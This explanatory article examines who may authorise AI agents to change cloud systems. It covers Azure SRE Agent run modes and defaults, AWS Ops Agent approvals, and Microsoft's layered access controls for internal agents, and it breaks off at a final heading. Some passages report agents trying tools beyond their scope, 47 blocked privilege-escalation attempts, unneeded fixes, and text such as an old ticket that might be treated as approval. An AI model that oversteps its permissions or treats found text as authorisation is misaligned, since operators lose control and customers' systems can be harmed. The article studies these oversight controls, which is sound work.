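# Who may authorise AI agents to change cloud systems, and who answers for the result

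## What is a decision right over a cloud system?

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and software over the internet. A provider is a company that owns and runs the machines; the best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer is an organisation that runs its own systems on those machines. Engineers used to keep these systems working themselves, with the help of scripts they wrote, but AI agents now share that work. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. On a cloud platform, those actions include changes to running systems, such as restarts, new settings, deployments and deletions. A decision right is the recognised power to decide one part of such a change, such as whether to approve it or call it off.

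Suppose an online shop's checkout service runs short of memory at 3 a.m., so pages slow down and then payments start to fail. Whoever deals with it has three options. Restarting the service frees the memory but drops any payment in progress. Giving the service more memory raises the bill. Deleting its environment (the servers, settings and storage it runs on) and building a fresh copy might fix a fault that a restart would not, but it might also destroy order records that nobody backed up. An engineer or an AI agent with the right access could do any of these.

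### How a change reaches the system

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, describe four ways in which engineers manage cloud systems: program libraries, typed commands, code files that declare the state they want, and clicks in a web portal. All four end in calls to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the platform accepts. Some requests read information, and others create, update or destroy things. An update may happen live, as when an engineer attaches an extra disk to a running virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, and a basic unit of cloud rental). It may also force the platform to destroy the machine and build another. Switching an Azure machine from the "standard" type to "spot" does this, so an engineer can destroy a server by editing a single attribute in a code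 file, without an explicit instruction to delete it.

Deleting a resource outright is no harder. An example in Microsoft's *Manage Azure resources by using the REST API* deletes a storage account with one three-line request. The lines hold the account's address, a credential and the host name, with no line for a reason or the name of a manager who agreed to the deletion.

The platform checks the credential. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure Resource Manager?*, a single management layer on Azure receives every request, whichever tool sent it, and authenticates and authorises it before passing it on. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the equivalent check on Amazon's platform. Identity and Access Management (IAM) matches the credential to a principal, which may be a user, an application or a role (an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily). It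 then checks the policies that apply to the request, which it denies by default. It allows the request if a policy permits the action, unless an organisation-wide policy leaves that action out or any policy explicitly denies it.

These rules do not depend on whether the principal is human, so an agent gets the same answer to a request as an engineer with the same role.

### The companies involved

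An agent adds two more parties, the vendor that supplies it and the developer that trained its language model. The shop could face three separate suppliers, but one company often fills several of these roles. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large systems running) to customers of its own cloud, so it is both provider and vendor. The model may come from another company. Microsoft lists Anthropic as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's direction, and Microsoft's own terms apply. Microsoft's *Model Provider Selection* explains that the customer chooses between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the service sets the version, so Microsoft decides when a newer model takes over. Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist* runs on Google's own Gemini models, which makes Google the provider, vendor and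 developer.

Before AI agents arrived, cloud companies already divided security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the cloud itself, and the customer secures what it puts there. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, while the customer patches the operating systems and applications it installed.

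The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the type of service, and Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sets out the usual arrangements. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare virtual machines. The provider looks after the buildings and hardware, and the customer looks after the operating system and everything above it. With platform as a service, the provider also looks after the operating system, and the customer remains responsible for its applications and data. With software as a service, the customer rents a finished program and is responsible only for its data, devices, accounts and identities, which remain its responsibility under every type of service.

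Who must fix the checkout fault depends on the type of cloud service. If the shop wrote its own checkout and runs it on rented virtual machines, the shop must fix the memory shortage. If it subscribes to a finished checkout program, the company that runs the program decides whether to restart it, and the shop can only complain. Sisodia and Khan (2022), in *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services*, cite a 2020 report by Oracle and KPMG in which only 18 per cent of respondents said they completely understood their duties for all types of service. Sisodia and Khan also list change management among the controls the customer must supply.

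The model deals in security tasks and in whole companies. From it the shop learns that the operating system is its own affair, but not which of its people may restart anything at night. One entry does matter a good deal for agents, though. Accounts and identities stay with the customer at every level of service, and an agent working in the customer's account acts through one of those identities. (Providers have since extended the model to AI.)

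### Six rights

Someone within the operator (the organisation that runs the system) still has to decide. *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004), a study of 256 enterprises, separates governance from management. Deciding whether to restart the checkout tonight is management. Governance determines who makes that type of decision (a decision right, in Weill's terms), who has a say without deciding (an input right), and how each of them answers for their part.

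"Authority" over a change lumps several decision rights together. Pulled apart, there are six:

- to set limits: fix in advance which changes may happen at all, to which systems and within what bounds
- to propose: put forward a particular change
- to approve: accept or refuse it
- to execute: carry it out
- to stop: halt it while it is under way
- to reverse: put the system back as it was

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided an organisation's decisions into initiation (proposing), ratification (approving), implementation (executing) and monitoring. They observed that the same people usually initiate and implement decisions, and that where those people do not bear the financial results, the organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to others. When a change to a shop's system fails, the owners lose the night's sales and the engineer on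 call does not, which is a reason for someone other than the engineer to approve the change. Fama and Jensen made an exception for small, simple firms whose owners make the decisions themselves, because there separation costs more than it saves. A shopkeeper who is also the engineer can therefore sensibly hold all six rights. An agent does not fit the exception, because it has no stake in the shop's takings.

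Stopping and reversing matter more for software than for most corporate decisions, since a change can go wrong within minutes and good tooling can often undo it. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* advises requiring a backout plan for every automated type of change, and AWS's tools can automatically halt a faulty rollout and restore the earlier version. AWS also acknowledges that some changes are hard to reverse. The right to reverse a deletion cannot be used without a backup. People exercise the right to set limits by writing organisation-wide policies in IAM, which can override permissions that a team has granted lower down.

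### Being able to and being allowed to

"Authorisation" has two meanings here. AWS uses the word for the software check described above, of whether the principal has the necessary permissions. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for an official management decision in which a senior official allows a system to operate and explicitly accepts the risk. That official is responsible and accountable for the security and privacy risks and must be a federal employee, so neither a contractor nor software can fill the role. Organisations outside government may have a similar process. It is clearest to use "permission" for the technical matter and "authorisation" for the organisation's decision.

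An agent can have permission to do something that nobody authorised it to do. Suppose the shop wants an agent to restart the checkout and, to save time, gives it the on-call engineer's role, which also permits deletion. The agent can now delete systems in production, the live systems that shoppers depend on, although nobody decided that it should. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can invoke, as shown by the tools available to it, from what it may do, which authorisation governs.

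The shop might try to close the gap by writing "only restart services" into the agent's instructions. That makes a deletion less likely but doesn't change the agent's permissions. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), such instructions can steer behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. The opposite mismatch can also occur, though it is at least visible, when a manager agrees to a rebuild over the phone and the platform blocks it because the engineer's role lacks the permission.

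Being accountable means having to answer for an outcome, whoever did the work, while being liable means owing money for a loss under a law or a contract. If a fault at the provider takes the checkout down, the contract may oblige the provider to pay something, but the shop's head of operations will still have to explain the outage to the directors. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, warns executives in its *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* that they cannot outsource risk to a provider. If someone compromises their data or makes it unavailable, they may face the financial, reputational and legal consequences themselves.

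### How people approve changes today

IT departments commonly sort changes into three classes, and Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* gives typical examples of each. Standard changes, such as adding memory or storage, are frequent and low-risk, and follow a pre-approved procedure. Normal changes, such as moving to a new data centre, are not pre-approved, so a board, a colleague or an automated check has to review them. Emergency changes deal with outages and security threats that cannot wait for a long review. For these, AWS's *Change Management categories and priorities*, an older white paper, recommends a smaller board whose members have the authority to accept risk quickly. It also suggests that a request for change include who wants the change, why, the known risks and a rollback plan. NIST's control on changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, also requires organisations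 to keep records of changes and monitor the activity around them.

The boards may achieve little. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports 2019 research on software delivery, which found that approval by people outside the team slowed delivery and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends peer review, in which a colleague checks and approves the author's change. Peer review also satisfies segregation of duties, a common regulatory rule that nobody may approve their own change. The research covers changes made by human teams, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

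The checkout fault fits two of these classes at once. Atlassian counts adding memory as a standard change and dealing with a server outage as an emergency. What settles the matter is the action the engineer picks. For a shop that runs its checkout on rented virtual machines, a plausible division of the six rights looks like this:

| Right | Restart | Enlarge | Delete and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
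| Set limits | Head of operations | Head of operations, with a maximum size | Head of operations |
| Propose | On-call engineer | On-call engineer | On-call engineer |
| Approve | Change board, months earlier, for all restarts | Change board, months earlier, up to the maximum size | Emergency board, by phone, that night |
| Execute | On-call engineer | On-call engineer | On-call engineer |
| Stop | On-call engineer or duty manager | On-call engineer or duty manager | On-call engineer, duty manager or emergency board |
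| Reverse | Nobody: dropped payments stay dropped | On-call engineer, by restoring the old size | On-call engineer, if a backup exists |

The engineer's role may well permit all three actions. The shop's policy and ordinary sense, neither of which is in IAM, keep the engineer from deleting the environment alone at 3 a.m. The environment holds order records, the manager would want a call, and the engineer will have to explain the result in the morning.

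### Why an agent is not a script

Many organisations have already automated overnight restarts. People approve the rule, and their approval covers each action that follows from it. Engineers write a runbook, a predefined procedure for a particular task. In *Implement change*, AWS advises starting with a manual process that works and then putting it into code. Colleagues can read every step and test it before it runs in production. For groups of servers that resize themselves and replace failed servers, AWS would drop the change ticket for each new server but keep change control over the group's settings and the image from which it builds servers.

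This works because anyone can tell from the rule what the acts will be, which is not true of an agent. Zhou and Zhang note that programmers fix the sequence of calls in conventional systems, whereas an agent chooses its steps at run time, based on what it reads along the way. An agent told to get the checkout working could restart, enlarge or rebuild part of the system. Permission for one of these acts does not necessarily cover the others, and a working checkout does not prove that the agent did only what it was permitted to do.

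While working, the agent might find an old support ticket that recommends a rebuild for exactly this symptom. The agent can use the ticket to inform its choice, but not as approval. According to Zhou and Zhang, one of the basic challenges is to keep such text from functioning as permission. Approvals can also become outdated. A manager who agreed at 3.05 to enlarge the service may not want it enlarged at 3.40, when the rush has passed and the change has not yet run.

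An agent need not hold every right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a model's output becomes an action only when the agent calls a tool that has the authority to change something. An agent that predicts a memory shortage or recommends a restart has changed nothing. The shop can let an agent only propose changes, or let it execute them once a person has approved, which vendors offer through a setting called the run mode. It can also let the agent propose, approve and execute alone. Nobody then sees the steps beforehand, so the shop must rely on the agent's limits for the control it got from reviewing the script's steps.

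## How does a customer give an AI agent authority to change its systems?

A customer gives an agent authority partly by granting it permissions, as it would an engineer, and partly by choosing settings in the agent's own software. Suppose the online shop runs its checkout on Azure and uses Azure SRE Agent. The agent's permissions determine whether it can access the checkout, and its run mode determines whether it must ask a person before restarting the checkout. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent must pass both checks before it can act on Azure infrastructure.

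### The agent's own permissions

Each agent gets its own managed identity, an account that Azure manages so that nobody has to store a password for it. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, whoever creates the agent chooses which resource groups (sets of related cloud resources) it will manage and one of two permission levels. Reader lets the agent view resources, logs and metrics. Privileged adds "contributor" roles, which allow changes, for the types of resource the service finds in those groups. If the creator chooses no groups, the identity starts with no permissions.

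An agent with Reader access can still make some changes, such as closing an alert about a checkout it can't restart. At either level, the identity also gets a role called Monitoring Contributor across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the resource groups. Microsoft includes this role so that the agent can acknowledge and close alerts, but the role also permits changes to monitoring settings.

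A customer can widen the agent's access by adding a resource group, which automatically gives the agent's identity its roles there. Access is harder to narrow precisely. Microsoft says customers can remove entire resource groups but not individual permissions. A careful customer would start the agent with the Reader role, then assign a custom role that permits only restarts of the checkout. Azure would then refuse any other change to the checkout.

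Microsoft adds some prohibitions of its own. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent never runs "delete" or "remove" commands, and it sends people to the Azure portal if they want something deleted. It also won't run commands on Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys, or modify a resource locked as read-only. It can run any other command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow.

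Microsoft's examples of write commands include one that assigns roles, so an agent whose identity may assign roles could itself grant authority. The ban on deletion also applies to commands, so it may not block an update that destroys a machine in order to replace it.

### Review and Autonomous

In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a fix and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it applies the fix and reports afterwards. Microsoft illustrates Review mode with a case much like the shop's. An app is slow because memory is running out, and the agent proposes a restart that may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. *Execute Mitigations* mentions a third mode, ReadOnly, for agents that only monitor, but *Run Modes* lists only Review and Autonomous.

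Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can press Approve. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes three lesser roles:

- Readers can look at the agent's conversations, logs and incidents.
- Standard Users can chat with the agent, ask it to do things and manage scheduled tasks.
- Authors write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a given kind of incident, but they can't chat with it or approve anything.

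On paper, the engineer asks and the manager approves, as Fama and Jensen would recommend, but in practice the separation may be weaker. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator. Someone who has no role in the agent but holds Owner or Contributor, two general Azure roles, on the agent's resource sees a banner offering to make them an Administrator. In a small team, the approver may well be the on-call engineer who set the agent up.

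Review is also limited to holding back operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails, posts to Microsoft Teams and queries outside data sources without approval, based on its own reasoning and the response plan's instructions. It could therefore tell the whole company about an outage that isn't happening.

The agent can also start workflows in GitHub Actions, a service that companies use to build and deploy software. Microsoft doesn't list starting a workflow among the operations that Review holds back, though a workflow can change production just as a restart can. A customer that relies on Review should check what its workflows do.

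Microsoft offers two further controls for these cases. A hook runs a safety check before or after a particular tool call. A tool access policy sets an individual tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny", so the shop could set the email tool to "ask". But tool policies override the run mode wherever they match, so an "allow" rule could presumably let through a change that Review mode would have stopped.

### Restarting the checkout, with and without permission

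In the earlier example, the checkout runs short of memory at 3 a.m. Suppose first that the shop chose Privileged, so the agent's identity can restart the service, and that the response plan is in Review.

1. The alarm triggers the agent, which reads the logs, checks for recent deployments and concludes that a restart would help.
2. The agent posts its proposal and evidence, with an "Approve action" button.
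3. The duty manager, who is an Administrator, presses the button.
4. The agent sends the restart request using its own identity. Azure checks that identity's permissions and allows it.
5. The agent checks whether memory has fallen and records the result.

Now suppose the shop chose Reader. The agent makes the same diagnosis, but Azure blocks the restart. The agent can then use on-behalf-of access, which temporarily gives it a named person's permissions.

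1. The agent tries the command with its own identity and gets an authorisation error.
2. It explains the refusal and shows a different button, "Grant permissions".
3. The duty manager presses it. She must be an Administrator and must be signed in with a work or school account.
4. The agent runs the command again with her credentials. If her own Azure permissions don't cover the restart, it still fails.
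5. The agent reports that it used temporary permissions and gives her name. It then goes back to its own identity.

The checkout restarts whichever button the manager presses, but Approve lets the agent use permissions the shop gave it months ago, while Grant permissions lends it her own. If she is senior, her Azure account may be able to do far more than restart a checkout. The prompt shows the scope of the permissions she is lending, but Microsoft's example of a scope is just the address of the management layer that every Azure request passes through, so she has to read the command itself to know what she is agreeing to.

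Permission and run mode combine as follows. Microsoft applies the rule about missing permissions in both modes:

| | Agent's identity may restart the checkout | Agent's identity may not |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Agent asks for approval, then restarts it | Agent asks an Administrator to lend permissions |
| Autonomous | Agent restarts it and reports afterwards | Agent asks an Administrator to lend permissions |

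Only one of the four combinations lets the agent restart the checkout overnight without waking anyone. An Autonomous agent with Reader permissions still has to wake someone. So if a shop leaves its agent at Reader, the permission gate keeps a person involved, which most people would expect the approval gate to do.

### What happens if nobody changes the settings

Microsoft describes Review as the default for new agents, which is rather misleading because it is true only of the agent's general mode. Every incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which starts as Autonomous. The general mode applies only where a plan or task has none. So when an alarm triggers a response plan, the agent by default acts without asking.

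The default contradicts Microsoft's own advice, so customers who follow that advice have to change the setting. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, and suggests watching what the agent proposes for two to four weeks before switching to Autonomous for the fixes that people always approve.

When Microsoft opened the preview to everyone in October 2025, Jain (2025) wrote in *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval". This is no longer true of a Privileged agent with a response plan left at its default.

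Users with the Author role can't approve even a single restart, but they can create and edit response plans, which include the autonomy level. Judging by the documentation, an Author could write a plan under which no restart ever needs approval. This right to set the agent's limits is stronger than the right to approve individual actions.

Microsoft has noticed a similar problem with scheduled tasks. When a Standard User creates a task through the API, the service rejects any mode more permissive than the agent's general one. The service checks this only at creation, so if an Administrator creates an Autonomous task and a Standard User later edits it, the task keeps its mode. The user could therefore change what the task does without anybody approving the new version.

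### AWS: a role, a trust policy and a list

AWS's equivalent is AWS Ops Agent, known until late 2026 as AWS DevOps Agent. AWS originally built it to investigate by reading logs and settings, and it could create only tickets and support cases. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, AWS introduced "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Directed actions that create or modify resources are off by default.

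If the shop ran on AWS, it would first set up an agent space, a container that defines which accounts and tools the agent can use. The agent then works by taking on IAM roles in those accounts. Each role has a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do, and a trust policy, which lists who may take it on.

The trust policy for the agent's role allows AWS's agent service to assume the role. Because the same service works for every AWS customer, another customer might point its agent at the shop's role, and the service might assume it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, AWS adds conditions that limit the role to agent spaces in the shop's own account.

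Tech Jack Solutions' *How to Secure AWS DevOps Agent* reproduces a sample policy that ends in a wildcard matching every agent space in the account. A customer with test and production agents in the same account should name the intended agent space instead. For a role in a second account, the policy's condition names a specific agent space.

To let the agent change things, an administrator registers a separate action role for each account and then switches on agent actions. AWS supplies a ready-made permissions policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*. It allows every action on every resource, including servers, databases, networks and stored files, except in nine groups of services that deal with identities, credentials, accounts and sharing. Within those groups, it allows only eight minor permissions, mostly for reading information.

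The agent never gets to use all of that at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature three days after its release and quotes AWS's explanation. The role is a ceiling. When someone approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials with an extra "session policy", which covers only the approved operation and the resources it affects. The agent can do only what both policies allow:

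effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

If the duty manager approves a restart of the checkout, those credentials can't resize the database, even though the role would permit it.

AWS also keeps a list of operations that can appear in a session policy, and customers can't add to it by broadening the role. The agent won't perform some operations, no matter who approves them. It won't delete resources, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. It won't change permissions boundaries, which are meant to limit identities such as its own. It also won't pass a role to another service, for example by launching a server with permissions attached, because the agent could then gain power indirectly.

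In his first test scenario, Takayama broke a demonstration system by deleting the network rule that let traffic reach its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but it couldn't carry out the plan because AWS's list didn't allow the operation, even though the role did. In the second scenario, the system had lost a network route. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama pressed the button to give it, the agent added the route and got the application working again.

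The two prepared faults show how AWS divides the work, though they can't be used to estimate how often the list covers a real repair. For a change on the list, the agent proposes it, a person approves it, and the agent carries it out. For everything else, the agent only makes recommendations. If the shop's checkout needed deleting and rebuilding, the agent could write out the steps, but an engineer would have to do the deletion.

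AWS documents a way round this. In its example, an automated pipeline passes the operations agent's findings to Kiro, AWS's coding agent, which edits the code and opens a pull request (a proposed code change for colleagues to review). Approving the pull request triggers the deployment, and AWS describes this approval as the only point at which a person is involved. The operations agent's refusals cover only the operations it carries out itself. Kiro and the deployment pipeline have their own permissions, which the shop would need to limit separately.

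By AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, customers were getting more information before they approved a change. AWS says the agent now proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for rolling it back, and that nothing runs until the customer approves. Customers can choose which actions to permit for each account and tool. Entries for 2 December in AWS's *Document history* describe plans that people can run one stage at a time, stop partway and roll back. The shop's manager could therefore approve, stop and reverse a change in the same place. With the agent's earlier written plans, the manager had to use the shop's own tools for all of that.

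In November, AWS also let teams connect an entire organisational unit (a group of AWS accounts) to the agent, instead of one account at a time. Later that month it added access profiles, which assign IAM roles to groups of the agent's users. Larger customers will probably need these profiles, because more accounts mean more people who might be asked to approve a change.

### Google Cloud

Google's nearest equivalent is Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers investigate faults and suggests fixes. Google Cloud customers can also use another company's agent. At its Ignite conference in 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of connectors that let Azure SRE Agent work with systems on Google Cloud and AWS.

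The Google Cloud connector uses identity federation, which means Google Cloud accepts an identity that Azure has verified, so nobody has to store a key. Google's IAM still determines what that identity can do in Google Cloud. Connections start with read access. Choosing "Write" in the agent's settings doesn't add permission on Google's side, so the shop's Google Cloud administrator has to grant it separately. If different people control the two settings, neither can give the agent write access alone.

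With Google Cloud, one connection can reach many projects if the identity it uses has roles in each. With AWS, the customer makes a separate connection for each account, with its own IAM role, but all the connections share one set of tools and approval rules. A customer that relaxed the approval rule for its AWS test account would also relax it for production, and would have to rely on the production account's role to block unwanted changes.

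### The defaults side by side

| Product | Default | Who can approve | Who can widen authority | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, on Azure | Agent starts in Review; response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous; deletion blocked | SRE Agent Administrators | Anyone who can assign Azure roles to the agent's identity; Authors and Administrators, through response plans | The agent, its identity, the operation, the time, the trigger and the result |
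| AWS Ops Agent | Changes off; once on, each needs approval; deletion blocked | Users to whom the customer has given access | Administrators who register the action role, edit its policy or switch on actions, within AWS's list | Actions and approvals under the approver's name, in AWS CloudTrail; the agent's reasoning during investigations, in a journal it can't edit |
| Azure SRE Agent, on Google Cloud (preview) | Read access | Depends on the customer's run mode and tool policies | Google Cloud administrators, together with whoever configures the connector | Supported actions under the agent's identity, in Google Cloud's audit logs; some reads only if the customer turns that on |

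The vendor makes several decisions before the customer makes any. Microsoft has decided that emails don't need approval and that incident plans should run unattended. AWS requires a person to approve every change to an AWS resource and offers no counterpart to Autonomous mode. Both have decided that their agents shouldn't delete things. A customer may agree with all of these decisions, but it is unlikely that anyone there consciously made them.

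Vendors can set tighter limits. At Ignite, Microsoft also previewed a debugging agent inside Azure Container Apps, a service for running applications. The agent uses the user's own identity, asks permission before it reads anything and can't change any resources.

The riskiest choice a customer can make when creating an Azure agent is to select Privileged instead of Reader, which gives the agent contributor roles across every resource group on the list. If the customer then writes a response plan and leaves its mode unchanged, the agent can restart, resize or reconfigure the systems those roles cover at any hour, without anyone's approval. If the customer chose Privileged but set its plans to Review, the danger is that someone can change a plan's mode in a menu months later.

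AWS's nearest equivalent is attaching the ready-made policy, which raises the limit on what the agent may do across a whole account. This adds less authority than it might appear to, because approval, the session policy and the list still apply. Even so, the policy seems a poor default to offer, because it covers nearly everything, while AWS tells customers to limit the role to the actions they want the agent to take.

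AWS is also working on a way for customers to skip some of the approvals. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on AWS Greenlight, a service that AWS released in preview at re:Invent on 1 December. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses automated reasoning, which proves statements by mathematical logic, to verify that the agents will stay within those rules. A proof covers every case to which a rule applies, while a test shows only how an agent behaved in the cases somebody tried.

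A proof can't show that the customer wrote the right rule. If the shop's rule lets the agent restart the checkout whenever memory runs low, a restart at noon on the busiest Saturday of the year would comply with it, even though it would drop hundreds of payments. A duty manager asked to approve that restart might have pressed Deny. Under Greenlight, whoever writes the rule has to anticipate such cases.

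## Who authorises AI changes inside the provider's own platform?

A provider's own staff decide which agents may change the machines and networks that its customers share. The online shop picks the permissions and run mode for an agent in its own account, but no setting there determines what the provider's agents may do. That account runs on equipment the shop can't see, such as the switches that pass traffic between servers. If one of the provider's agents reconfigures a switch, the shop's checkout may recover or fail along with many other customers' systems.

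Providers publish little about how they control these agents. The most detailed account is *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). It describes the access rules for more than 20 agents that work on a cloud network spanning hundreds of datacentres.

### An identity with three parts

Every request from one of these agents carries a compound identity. One part is a token (a temporary digital pass) from the person who set the agent to work, and another is the agent's own managed identity. The third is the context, which includes the incident that prompted the work and any time limit. The agent can do only what all three allow:

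effective access = person's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ context

Suppose an engineer may read and reconfigure any switch in Europe, the agent's role lets it read data from switches anywhere, and the incident concerns one datacentre in Dublin. The agent can then read data from that datacentre's switches and do nothing else.

Here, the engineer's permissions only set an upper limit on what the agent can do, whereas on-behalf-of access in Azure SRE Agent uses a person's permissions to let the agent do more.

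Compound identity also links every entry in the audit log to a person. Malik and colleagues say the log built confidence in the agents inside the company. But an agent can act only while that person has an active session, which they admit causes trouble when incidents happen after hours. The provider could ask an engineer to stay signed in, but the agent might then act in her name while she was asleep, and her name in the log would be poor evidence that she had decided anything.

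### One request, six checks

The permissions have five layers, which run from the whole platform down to the details of a single request. Suppose a switch in a datacentre labelled dc2 starts dropping traffic, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent wants to look the switch up in TopologyService, a tool that holds information about the network's layout. The authorisation software checks the compound identity first and then each layer:

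1. **Identity:** the engineer's token is still fresh and the agent's identity is valid.
2. **Platform:** the request comes from a member of the right security group.
3. **Tool:** the agent's role includes TopologyService. It may not include DeviceProxy, a different tool.
4. **Function:** the role permits looking up a device but not updating its configuration.
5. **Parameter:** the role covers datacentres dc1, dc2 and dc3, so this request passes. One about dc9 would fail.
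6. **Context:** there is an open incident, and the request stays within a limit of ten devices.

The agent gets its data. If it then tries to update the switch's configuration, the software blocks the update at the fourth check. All this takes 3.2 milliseconds on average.

Most refusals came at the parameter layer, where an agent had chosen a permitted operation but its parameters exceeded the allowed limits. Malik and colleagues consider this layer essential because an agent allowed to query any device could map the entire network. They also found that agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because the model hallucinates abilities they don't have.

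The team that owns each tool decides what agents can do with it. The team writes the rules in a file, and its designated reviewers must approve any edit. For the first three months, the rules were managed centrally. After the teams took over, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. The comparison had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

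An approved edit reaches production within 30 seconds, even if it contains a mistake. Tool teams can't override some platform-wide rules, but the design still assumes that each team knows enough about security to write a correct policy. The study lists this assumption among its limitations.

### Handing the change to a playbook

The agent now knows which setting is wrong and can't correct it. It can pass the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in advance. The playbook runs under its own identity, which can hold write permissions that agents can't get. Microsoft has more than 60 of them. Riskier work needs a higher tier of authorisation:

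| Tier | Duration of access | Purpose | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Indefinite | Reading and diagnosis | Read |
| Temporary elevation | Up to eight hours | Configuration changes | Act through a playbook only |
| Multi-party approval | One operation | High-risk production writes | Nothing: it can't start the process |

In the top tier, several people must approve each operation, and an agent can't open the request, however good its record. Malik and colleagues reason that a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next should never be able to authorise its own high-risk changes. The rule is stricter than that reasoning requires, because an agent that opened a request would still need people to approve it. But the rule does ensure that a person has decided to request the change before anyone else approves it.

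A playbook fixes the steps, but the agent still recommends which playbook to run. A playbook that takes a switch out of service may pass every test and still cause an outage if the agent picks the only healthy switch left. The reviewers approved the steps, perhaps months earlier, without knowing about the current fault.

A playbook that acts on the advice of an agent with fewer permissions also creates some risk of the confused deputy problem that AWS's trust policies guard against. Limits on parameters and context reduce this risk if the playbook's own role includes them.

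### What "zero unauthorised writes" means

Over eight months in production, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at the reported rate of 450 daily agent operations. These figures are good evidence that a provider can run this many checks without disrupting its engineers' work, but much weaker evidence that the agents' changes were safe.

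"Unauthorised" means outside policy. If the policy lets a playbook restart a switch and the restart cuts off a thousand customers, the count of unauthorised writes is still zero. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), reports that in under 5 per cent of cases the agents applied a fix when nothing needed fixing, though no customer saw any effect. If the same rate held for the 1,474 playbook runs in the access-control study, up to about 70 of them would have been unnecessary, even though all of them could have been authorised.

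Wei (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, proposes defining an agent's authority by the effects its task allows instead of the tools it may use. A rule for the faulty switch might then cap how many customers a repair can disconnect. That comes closer to what customers care about, but the provider would have to predict the effects of each change correctly.

Even taken at face value, zero unauthorised writes in 1,474 playbook runs doesn't rule out a true rate of about 0.2 per cent, or one run in 500. If each run has the same small chance *p* of producing an unauthorised write, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

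The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they probably aren't. Sixty playbooks would average about 25 runs each, and a flaw in one would tend to show up in every run. Counting each playbook as a single trial raises the upper limit to about 5 per cent. The true rate may well be zero, but eight clean months aren't enough to establish that.

The study is also unclear about how much work the system did. The abstract mentions "thousands of operations daily", while the results give 450 a day for all the agents together. The 1,474 playbook runs come from a "measurement period" of unstated length. If that period was the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day. Individual steps within playbooks might explain the gap, but the study doesn't give that explanation.

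The statements about write access don't quite agree either. One table describes agents as "read only". In another, they can write to telemetry (monitoring data) and to corporate and DevOps systems (the tools staff use to build and release software), but not to the core platform or network devices, where a mistake could most directly break the network.

The companion paper is harder to reconcile with this. Malik describes an Execution Agent that applies fixes to the infrastructure and adapts as it sees the results, with over 90 per cent of well-understood faults resolved without human involvement. Agents gain autonomy as their success rate rises and lose it automatically if failures mount. Both papers can be right if the Execution Agent works through playbooks and promotion never reaches the high-risk tier. Neither paper states these conditions, and an agent that adapts its execution doesn't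 seem to be following a fixed sequence of steps.

All of these figures come from people assessing their own employer's system, which is normal in this field. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, found that every report on operations agents in production came from the operator that built the agent, and that none had been independently replicated.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems built on language models and found only two that could make changes. Neither had been through a controlled comparison in production, the only kind of evidence the paper accepts for better outcomes. By that standard, a deployment like Microsoft's shows that people use the system, but not that it improves outcomes.

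### What Google, AWS and Microsoft disclose about other agents

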